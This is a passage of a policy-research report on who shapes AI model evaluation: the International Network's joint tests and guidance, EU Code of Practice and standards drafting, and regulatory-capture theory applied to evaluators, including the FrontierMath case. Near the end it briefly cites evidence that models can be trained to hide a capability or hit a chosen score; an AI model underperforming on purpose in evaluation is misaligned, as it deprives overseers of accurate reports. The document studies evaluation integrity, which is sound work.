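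The evidence from February doesn't fit that pattern well. The judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan co-led the exercise, and Kiswahili wasn't among the six languages with more than 5 per cent disagreement. India isn't a member of the Network, so Hindi and Telugu had no national institute to shut out. A simpler explanation is that AI models have seen less text in these languages. Whatever the cause, a Kenyan ministry that relied on the automated scores would get less accurate information than most other members would. Nothing on record gives Kenya's institute the right to rerun the test with a different judge.

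The study is better evidence of who did what than of why. It relies on public reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Seven of the 29 records are blank because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders. The documents are also inconsistent in places. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a third leader of the July exercise, while the exercise's own report lists only Singapore and Britain. The documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and couldn't, or were happy to leave that to others. The researchers plan to interview participants to find out.

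### From San Diego to written guidance

The Network then turned to written guidance. After the American centre hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should say what a test is for, publish enough for others to repeat it, report their uncertainty and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. Institutes are unlikely to object to any of these points. According to UK AISI, the open questions included what to test first when money is short and which methods to keep secret.

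In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with its first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. Its introduction credits "the work of Network members" without naming a drafter. Britain had said it would lead the drafting, so British staff probably wrote much of the text. But the guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, which is draft guidance from the US standards agency (NIST), where the American centre is housed. The three principles in *Best Practice* for designing a test (comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled costs) follow the NIST draft, and it repeatedly refers readers to that draft for details.

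Evaluators who follow the guidance score every model they compare by the same criteria, check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and record each change they make to a test. But the guidance sets no pass marks, because interpreting results was outside its scope. In the cyberattack example at the start, either mix of easy and hard tasks would comply, as long as the testers explained their choice.

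The paper also leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and how to build new tests. After the accidents of that summer, these were among the topics governments most wanted to know about. The paper starts with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first, which is a sensible reason, and it suggests that later publications may cover the rest.

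Participants at the San Diego meeting failed to agree on report templates, and the guidance has no section on them. Individual members wrote about several of the other open questions under their own names. Singapore's institute wrote *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), and Canada's wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?*. France wrote about what to prioritise. These posts do not commit other members, but the Network could start from them if it later writes guidance on the same subjects.

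None of the members describes the guidance as binding. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents it as an aid to evaluators. The American centre was more open about what it wanted from the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which announced the points of agreement in February, said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for high-quality measurement. It also claimed that the consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including the draft guidance.

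Governments normally send officials abroad to advance national interests, so this statement is unusual mainly for its frankness. Britain's AI minister had said something similar in DSIT's December press release, promising that his country would "lead from the front". The American claim to have shaped the consensus is hard to assess, because the eight points are so ordinary that ten institutes might have arrived at them separately, and nobody has published what the other nine wanted beforehand. American influence on the July guidance is clearer, since the text cites the NIST draft at one step after another.

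### How a tool becomes the default

Singapore built Moonshot and Britain built Inspect to run their own tests, and no government ever voted for either. The joint exercises then needed a common format, because the first one had shown how much time goes into reconciling different ones, and the leaders' software was the obvious choice. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that in the second exercise, members agreed on their prompts for the cybersecurity tests beforehand and found that this made the work faster and the results more robust.

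Singapore then put the datasets and metrics from the language tests on Moonshot for anyone to use. The 2026 guidance tells new evaluators that Inspect and Moonshot come with many public benchmarks already installed. It also advises them to consider whether others have reported results on the same benchmark, which makes popular benchmarks more popular. By the time governments negotiate a binding standard, switching to a different test could mean losing the comparison with years of earlier results. In the setter model, this makes the draft harder to amend.

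An institute's software can influence a test even when the institute does not take part. The American centre was not involved in the July 2025 exercise, but the cybersecurity strand used the centre's version of a benchmark called Cybench.

Software also contains scoring rules, which can change a model's score substantially. In the same strand, agents had ten tries at each of 79 tasks in another benchmark, Intercode. One model solved 45 of these tasks on some tries and failed them on others. All 45 count as solved if one success in ten is enough, but none do if the model has to succeed every time, so the choice of rule moves its score by 57 percentage points. The first rule suits a test of what an attacker could do, since an attacker only has to succeed once, and the second suits a company that wants a reliable assistant.

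Members can propose another method, but they may need computing power to show that it works. In July 2025, the AI judge had to identify the type of task as well as decide whether the agent had behaved acceptably. The French team noticed that the testers already knew the type, so they wrote simpler instructions for the judge and tried them on a model they ran themselves. An institute that can't run models would have to ask the leader to try its idea. Seah and colleagues report what they learned about method from the French variation, but they didn't use it in the main safety findings.

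Templates can become defaults in much the same way. NIST runs a consortium of companies and other organisations that is preparing "zero drafts" of standards for testing AI. These are preliminary texts, made as thorough as possible, that NIST will submit to private standards bodies. A standards committee can discard a zero draft, but if the draft is thorough, the committee will probably edit it rather than start again. Another group in the consortium is writing templates for documenting models and tests. One of the consortium's stated aims is to promote AI developed in the United States.

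Defaults can change over time. Moonshot is open source, so anyone can modify it, and it competes with Inspect. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, and the guidance warns evaluators about tests on which the best models all score highly. Scoring conventions and report formats will probably last longer than any particular set of tasks.

### The case for leaving the work to a few institutes

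There are good reasons to let the most capable institutes run the tests. Comparisons between languages are of little use if each institute uses different settings. Testing can also take a lot of work. In February 2025 Britain ran about 130,000 attempts at individual questions from the French benchmark. If ten institutes each built a testing platform, they would spend much of their effort solving the same problems. Kenya and Canada supplied knowledge of languages that the leaders needed, and didn't have to run the models because Singapore did. The guidance also recommends keeping test questions private, because models can learn the answers in training, and this is easier with three institutes than with ten.

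But the first exercise also shows the risk of relying on one institute. Singapore's original maths score of 89.9 per cent was about six points too low. It would have looked reasonable on its own, but the three teams found the error because they had all run the same test. In February 2025, Australia and Japan provided a similar check with little extra work when each repeated Singapore's test in a single language. Because they used the same prompts and settings, they could have caught a software fault but not a poor definition of harm.

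## How independent experts drafted the European Union's AI code and standards

The International Network's guidance isn't binding, but the European Union's AI Act obliges companies to evaluate general-purpose models that could pose "systemic" risks, which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act doesn't explain in any detail how to do this, so thirteen outside experts wrote a Code of Practice, which they finished in July 2025. A separate committee took on the technical standards for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring. Campaigners, journalists and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, have looked into how these drafters worked, so the EU is the best-documented case of experts writing evaluation duties for many governments at once.

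The thirteen had little to copy. In November 2024, the month of the Code's first draft, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues reported in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that no standards existed for evaluations of general-purpose models, although the EU already required companies to carry them out. They proposed a standing group of vetted researchers to write such standards and keep revising them, because rigid rules could do harm in such a fast-changing field. The thirteen, by contrast, had about nine months to produce a single text.

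### Choosing the drafters

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, invited applications in the summer of 2024. Its *Call for expression of interest* (2024) required chairs and vice-chairs to be academics or other independent experts, with no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. Applicants had to declare their interests, but the Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed. It paid them nothing, although the work would take up part of every week until the following April. Unpaid drafters don't depend on the Office for income, but few people can volunteer for that long unless a university or a donor pays their salary.

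The idea of independent chairs came from the EU's earlier code on disinformation. According to Euronews (2024), critics thought the companies had promised too little in the first version, in 2018, and the Commission then pressed the companies to appoint an independent academic to chair the revision.

The Office picked five chairs and eight vice-chairs for four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, risk reduction, and companies' internal governance. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group responsible for evaluations. One of his two vice-chairs, Alexander Zacherl, had helped build the technical team at Britain's AI Security Institute and previously worked at DeepMind. Bengio chaired the group on risk reduction. His vice-chairs were the lead writer of the International AI Safety Report and a co-founder of the British institute.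 The biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* show that five of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs had worked on the report, advised on it or helped set up the institute. Any agreement between the Code and the report about which risks matter is therefore partly due to their shared authorship.

The AI Office acted as the secretariat, but it had more power than most secretariats. It chose the chairs, decided who could take part, ran the meetings and proposed the list of risks that the evaluation group started from. It would later help judge whether the Code was adequate, and then supervise the companies that signed it.

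Two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), did some of the routine work as contractors. The Office described their job as logistics and administration, including "consolidating inputs". *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, quotes insiders who said the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Consolidating comments could matter a good deal in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, because the chairs may have known many comments only from a summary.

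All three contractors had ties to developers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave the firm a partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. CEPS has Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year. The two campaign groups took the matter to the Ombudsman in June 2025, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025).

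Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. He wanted to know whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. The campaigners didn't identify any comment that a contractor had distorted, but they would have needed both the comments and the summaries to find one.

### What changed between the drafts

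The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second five weeks later. In the second, the chairs mostly clarified the text and added detail, and they warned that a passage might be unchanged only because they hadn't got to it yet. The third followed on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July.

The first draft required developers of models with systemic risk to follow "best-in-class evaluation practices", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Such wording keeps a text from going out of date. But because there was no agreed standard, best practice meant whatever the leading laboratories and institutes were already doing, so developers would partly define their own duty.

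The biggest documented changes came between the second and third drafts.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks that companies must assess | On a list of other risks for "potential consideration" |
| Copyright in other people's datasets | Carry out due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
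| Models that infringe copyright | Prohibit infringing uses | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

The first of these changes matters most for evaluation, because companies have to test for the risks on the compulsory list. In papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for discrimination to move to the optional list. Under the third draft, a company needed to assess an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

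This is fairly good evidence of influence. The chairs had put discrimination on the compulsory list before the companies objected, so they hadn't shared the companies' view all along. But a good legal argument may have persuaded them. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants. The campaigners could answer that the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. Either reading is defensible. In the final Code, discrimination stayed off the compulsory list, which has four entries: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

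Companies also resisted external evaluation, although a non-profit representative told the campaigners that this was "nothing compared to" the fight over copyright. Under the final Code, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless it is comparable to one already judged acceptably safe, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception avoids repeating work. The second is more worrying, because it depends on how hard a company looks, and qualified evaluators are scarce. However, Paskov and colleagues point out that under the AI Act the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or use independent experts, so a company that finds no evaluator may still face outside scrutiny.

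### The dispute over access

Developers could talk to the chairs in separate workshops. The AI Office had announced these workshops from the start, on the grounds that the Code was mainly for developers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the companies on the workshop list.

The other 350 or so organisations had to make do with crowded online meetings in which they couldn't unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance through a polling platform and voted on one another's, and the Office normally considered the ten most popular. They had little time to read the drafts, and many of the charities had only one or two people following the whole process. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and learned there that only minor changes were still possible.

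Google complained that the process was unfair to developers because other participants heavily outnumbered them. Developers were heavily outnumbered in the meetings, but they had more chances to speak.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had been able to take part through the same channels, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Office had promised developers workshops in its own call, in addition to the general meetings. The Commission could have made a better defence by pointing out that the AI Act let the Office invite developers to help draw up the Code, while other groups could only support the process, and that developers know more than anyone about which tests are feasible. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, thought the arrangement could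 be seen as a compromise between including civil society and giving developers direct access.

This justifies holding the workshops but not keeping them private. The Office had said it would make the discussions transparent, for example by giving every participant the minutes, but the campaigners' sources said it never distributed any. Sharing the minutes would have caused almost no delay, and a consumer group could have used them to answer a developer's argument before the chairs acted on it.

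The last stage was even less visible. Participants had to send their final comments by 30 March 2025, and the chairs then worked in private for more than three months. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. With no published draft between March and July, outsiders could not easily tell which request had led to which change.

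### Signatures and approval

The companies' objections went beyond single clauses. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft told governments that it went further than the AI Act allowed. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and described the working groups as led by civil society. The American government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. According to Fortune (2025), some of the European lawmakers who had helped write the Act worried instead that the Commission was giving in to this pressure.

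Developers had a strong bargaining position because the Code was voluntary and the drafters' work would be wasted if none of them signed. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the drafters wanted to give the companies just "enough to get them to sign". Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* reported that, the day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI all said they were still studying the text. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed within weeks. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

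A company that refuses to sign the code must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories got some leeway in the first year if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. The European Commission said it would enforce the rules with fines from 2 August 2026.

Member states took part through the AI Board, a committee of their representatives. A Board subgroup met the chairs during the drafting, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. After the experts finished, the Board and the Commission had to assess the Code. On 1 August 2025 they found it adequate and did not change the text.

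The rules on general-purpose models were due to take effect the next day. Governments that disliked a clause would have had to reject the Code and leave companies without an agreed way to comply, or wait for the Commission to write its own rules. In the setter model's terms, this was close to an accept-or-reject vote with an unattractive fallback. Governments may still have had a say, because they could have raised objections with the chairs earlier.

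### The standards committee

The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write AI standards, and in 2023 the Commission formally asked them for standards to support the AI Act. The requested standards deal with high-risk systems rather than frontier models, but the committee faces similar questions, such as how to manage risks and how to show that a system complies.

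A company that follows one of these "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the law once the European Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes the wording valuable. The Commission says seven of its officials have joined JTC 21 as observers who explain the law but don't vote or draft.

The committee's meeting in Stavanger in May 2025 brought together more than 300 experts from 24 countries, supported by over 1,000 specialists in national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Slides in a Council of the EU document attribute the committee's delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

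The drafts had problems of substance too. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials and scientists reviewed all of them and found faults in the level of technical detail and in how the standards fitted together. The Commission also decided that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, couldn't cover the Act's rules on quality management, because the standard's concept of risk was fundamentally different from the Act's.

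Critics and the Commission disagree about who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) put civil society's share at 9 per cent, and the group later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied with a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right, since the Commission's covers far more kinds of people. An independent expert may also be a consultant with industry clients, and the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them.

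In October 2025 the boards that supervise the committee decided to speed up its work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see them "for information and final comments". If a draft did well in the public consultation, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the usual formal vote. Two weeks earlier they had stopped registering new proposals unrelated to the AI Act until the consultation was over, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

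Several committee members warned that the fast track could undermine consensus, as the law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025). CEN and CENELEC called it exceptional and temporary, and said the consultation would remain open to all the usual participants. But when they skip the final vote, they defer consultation comments to the next version of the standard. Members can vote a draft down, but if they accept it, their comments won't change the text that companies first have to follow. Choosing experts who were "already active" also saves time, though it probably favours organisations that can afford to send someone to every meeting.

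CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act and might issue guidance to fill the gap. Even a standard published on time will need the Commission's review before it has full legal effect.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, hadn't finished her inquiry either. On 30 April 2026 she wrote to the Commission's president that important questions about transparency remained, including public access to minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The EU's highest court has ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts and minutes because they aren't law yet.

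The Commission also rejected the campaigners' proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would exclude AI providers and their expertise. That is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but the committee could keep them as members and publish the names of their employers.

### Speed, openness and the role of EU law

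The thirteen experts finished the Code just over nine months after their opening meeting, ten weeks past the deadline of 2 May 2025. JTC 21 was more than five years old by the time its standards were due. This comparison overstates the advantage of a small group, because the committee had a harder job. The Commission's checklist calls for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce, whereas the experts could settle for "reasonable efforts" in the Code.

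The faster process was also more open in one respect, because anyone could read three successive drafts of the Code. Campaigners used them to match a changed clause to a lobby paper. JTC 21 gives many more people a formal right to take part, but its rules keep working documents inside the organisations involved. Committees are slow because many people have to agree, and publishing drafts would add little time.

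The timing of the small group's work also matters. Independent experts wrote the first draft of the Code, and participants then had three rounds to challenge it. CEN and CENELEC brought in their small group at the end, when the other members had the least chance to change anything. An international drafting body that needs to move fast would do better to have a small group write the first draft, as with the Code, and also to publish a draft before the closing stage.

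Much else about the European case depends on EU law. The chairs could make demands of developers because the Act already required evaluations and the Commission could impose common rules if the Code failed. The International Network has no such fallback, so drafters may have to concede more than the chairs did to get companies to adopt a common test. The Act also gave the chairs and developers a definition of systemic risk to argue from, while signatories of the Paris Declaration would first have to agree on one.

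Outsiders also learned a good deal about the European process because they had legal means to investigate it. The Ombudsman obtained a detailed written reply from the Commission and inspected documents from the standards organisations. The Network's members answer to their own parliaments and auditors, but no one has similar authority over the Network as a whole.

The EU also funds some of the opposition. It gives an average of about €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, and €366,000 a year to the trade unions' confederation, in both cases for work on standards of all kinds. The unions' representative leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness. The International Network has no common budget, so it would have to find a government or donor willing to pay people to criticise its drafts.

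## How developers can capture the body that tests them

Developers could lobby the drafters of the EU's Code and threaten not to sign it. They have more ways to influence the people who test their models, because these evaluators need access to the models and may also depend on developers for money or future jobs. Social scientists have several theories of how such dependence leads to capture. The differences between these theories matter because an evaluator who is safe from one kind of pressure may be exposed to another.

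### What has to be shown

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think people allege capture more often than they demonstrate it. They say a convincing case needs an independent standard of the public interest and evidence that policy shifted consistently away from that standard and towards the industry's interests. It also needs evidence that the industry wanted the shift and did something that plausibly caused it.

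Some definitions are much looser. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process through which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". That is too broad to be useful here, because it includes influence that makes results more accurate. If Meta had spotted the software problem that lowered Singapore's first maths score for Llama and persuaded the institute to fix it, the correction would count as capture under this definition.

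An institute's scoring changes can consistently favor developers even if it hasn't been captured. Suppose it changes its scoring 12 times after talking to developers, and 11 of the changes help them. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, at least 11 would help about 3 times in 1,000. But developers complain about errors that make their models look bad and may keep quiet about the others, so an institute that fixed only real errors could end up with the same record. To tell the difference, someone would have to check whether each change made the test more accurate.

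Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good. An institute that treated borderline results leniently but still reported the alarming ones would be weakly captured, and closing it would leave the public worse off.

### Large stakes and small ones

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why an industry often gets the rules it wants. Suppose a rule saves three companies $100 million each and costs 300 million people $2 each. The public loses twice as much as the companies gain, but nobody will spend an afternoon reading the draft rule to save $2, while each company can afford a team of lawyers. Stigler thought industries often used this advantage to keep out competitors. One of his examples was American truck weight limits in the early 1930s,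 which tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with railways.

In AI, the result could be a test that is expensive to take and easy to pass. A company that spends $1 billion on training could easily pay $5 million to test each model, but the same bill could ruin a start-up. The large company would also benefit from the low pass mark.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of whom feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed effects on competition. One, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars anyway. This argument is more convincing for companies that train the most expensive models than for developers who adapt or give away smaller ones.

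### Paying an evaluator to keep quiet

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) gives a reason why an official would go along with the industry, which Stigler's theory doesn't. In their model, a government pays a company according to its costs and relies on an agency to find out what those costs are. The agency sometimes finds proof that they are low. It can't invent evidence, but it can hide this proof. The company then keeps collecting payments meant for a high-cost firm and can share the gain with the agency.

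The same reasoning applies to AI testing. Suppose 40 per cent of new models have a dangerous capability and the evaluator's tests detect it in half of these, so the evaluator has proof of danger for 20 per cent of all new models. Reporting the proof would delay the launch and cost the developer $10 million, so the developer would spend up to that amount to suppress it. Cash would be too obvious, so the developer offers favours, and each dollar it spends on them is worth 50 cents to the evaluator. The evaluator can therefore gain up to $5 million by staying silent.

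The government could keep the evaluator honest by paying it $5 million for each danger it proves, or $1 million per model on average. It could also reduce what the developer gains when the evaluator hides a danger. If every model had to start with a limited release, whatever the tests found, proof of danger might cost the developer only another $4 million. The government could then cut the reward to $2 million, or $0.4 million per model on average, saving $0.6 million per model. If the slower release costs the public $0.5 million per model in delayed benefits, the rule produces a net gain of $0.1 million per model.

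Without the threat of capture, the government would not need to offer a reward, and the limited release would only cost money, ignoring any safety benefit. So developers with safe models face a slower launch because an evaluator might be bribed, even though nobody bribes anyone in this example. Laffont and Tirole reached the same general conclusion, that the best response to possible capture is partly to reduce what the industry can gain from regulators' decisions.

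Their model may also explain why a developer has more to offer an evaluator than a consumer group does. A developer with a dangerous AI system gains when the evaluator withholds its findings, but a consumer group usually wants them reported, as the government does.

The reward would work less well in practice, because proof of danger often depends on a judgement, such as whether one success in ten tries counts. An evaluator who earned $5 million for each danger would have a reason to find more of them.

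### Access, jobs and contracts

Early access to models is probably the most valuable favour a developer can offer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework. The AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which the MPs said did not guarantee access before release. A developer can therefore make the institute's staff cautious without threatening to withhold access.

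Developers also depend on the institutes that test them. A developer that refused to let a respected institute test its model would face pressure to explain why, especially if its rivals had agreed. This pressure protects a well-known institute more than a new one, and it protects both less if all the developers become reluctant at the same time.

A legal right to test would make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill for access. On 10 November the Australian government proposed requiring frontier developers to allow independent evaluation. A parliamentary committee has since recommended evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Neither proposal has become law.

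Career ties can also give developers influence over evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that evaluators may take jobs at companies they have assessed, and that those who come from developers may still own shares they can't yet sell. Such shares create a conflict of interest even if the developer never offers the evaluator anything. An evaluator with $2 million of a developer's stock would lose $100,000 if her report lowered the share price by 5 per cent.

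Banning such people would deprive the body of expertise, because developers employ many of those who know how to test frontier models. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few experts were independent of the industry. Because of this shortage, developers also compete to hire the people who test them, which makes a job offer a more effective favour.

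Paid contracts work in a similar way. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that outside evaluators who depend on repeat business may produce favourable assessments to keep their customers. Koivula and Tlaie use the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and also earned large consulting fees from it. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. This hardly served Andersen's long-term interest, since the firm collapsed soon after Enron did. An evaluator with a reputation to lose has a reason to be honest if outsiders are likely to discover its mistakes.

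The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to appoint external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company hires its own auditor, so one that seems too strict could lose the next contract to a more lenient one.

### Controlling the evidence

A developer can also make an evaluator's work harder, for example by sending it too much information. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how companies do this to American agencies. An agency must consider the comments it receives on a proposed rule, and courts may overturn the rule if the agency ignores an important one. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to send long, technical comments. Consumer groups can't keep up and drop out, so the agency ends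 up negotiating only with the companies.

AI tests produce so much material that evaluators can miss a worrying result even if nobody meant to hide it. Someone who spent one minute on each of the roughly 130,000 attempts that Britain ran in February 2025 would need almost 2,200 hours, which is more than a working year. A developer could also hide a result deliberately by handing over every transcript, and still claim to be transparent.

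In nine of the 17 interviews conducted by Wei and colleagues, experts mentioned companies managing information, usually by withholding it. They cited missing details about training data and OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Overload came up in only one interview, but it may become more common as institutes gain the right to demand documents.

Developers sometimes supply the test itself. They know their models well and can build tests cheaply, and some tests must be adjusted repeatedly to suit a particular model, which is hard for outsiders to do. But Thurnherr and colleagues describe an obvious conflict of interest, particularly if governments use the results. They also cite evidence that developers can train a model to hide a capability or aim for a chosen score. Both are easier for a developer that knows the questions, even if somebody else runs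 the test.

Finally, a developer may control what gets published. Suppose it hires five evaluators to look for a dangerous capability that its model has, and each has a one in five chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one finds nothing. The developer can publish that report and keep the other four confidential. All five evaluators may be honest, so checking their independence would not reveal the problem.

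### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

One well-documented case combined ownership of the questions, payment and secrecy. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians to test AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of them, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2 per cent. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to disclose that OpenAI had supported the work. Some of the mathematicians hadn't known this when they wrote their problems.

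Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted in January 2025 that this had been a mistake. He said that a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing 50 more and would withhold their solutions from OpenAI in order to check OpenAI's results.

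Epoch was candid about the secrecy but couldn't establish whether the score was sound. Outsiders can't easily verify a verbal promise, and the set of hidden solutions wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its result. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. This doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because in December OpenAI had tested a different version, had probably let it use more computing power, and had used an older set of problems. But readers in December couldn't tell how much these choices mattered.

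By Carpenter and Moss's standard, OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch is a conflict of interest but not a proven case of capture. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owned most of it and restricted what Epoch could disclose, but nobody has shown that Epoch made the problems easier or scored the answers generously. The same arrangement would have been much more serious if a government had used the benchmark to decide whether a model was safe.

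### Sharing the developers' outlook

An evaluator who takes no favours may still see things the way developers do. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak argues that regulators more readily accept a view from people they identify with, look up to or know socially. Before 2008, many American bank regulators had come to share bankers' faith in financial innovation.

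In seven interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts said that social and intellectual status was an important channel of influence in AI. Executives tended to present "the builders" as the only people who understood the technology. None of the experts thought officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. Evaluators may be closer to the industry than officials are. One interviewee recalled asking a small group at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

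The "employee-like access" proposed in Australia could make this problem worse while solving the problem of access. In 2009, Columbia professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which stationed examiners inside large banks. Staff told him that examiners became deferential to the banks they supervised, partly because they needed the banks' goodwill to get information. His report relied on staff impressions, though the staff had experience doing the job.

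A shared outlook can change which risks evaluators focus on without making them lenient. Staff from a laboratory that worries about AI escaping human control may test for that danger very strictly but pay less attention to discrimination. It is hard to call this capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the laboratory may never have intended it. An evaluator may also share a developer's view because both have looked at the same evidence.

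### What the surveys can and can't show

Wei and colleagues' study is the most systematic early attempt to find out which channels of influence matter in AI policy. The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, information management in 9, status in 7, influence over the media in 7, and donations and gifts in 4.

These figures measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much influence companies had through it. The interviewer also showed each expert a list of channels, which probably brought some to mind. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and the researchers contacted nobody then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy had already been captured.

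The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the EU's AI Act was in force and the International Network existed. They contain little about evaluators, although some experts worried that AI auditors were not independent enough and attended the same events as the industry.

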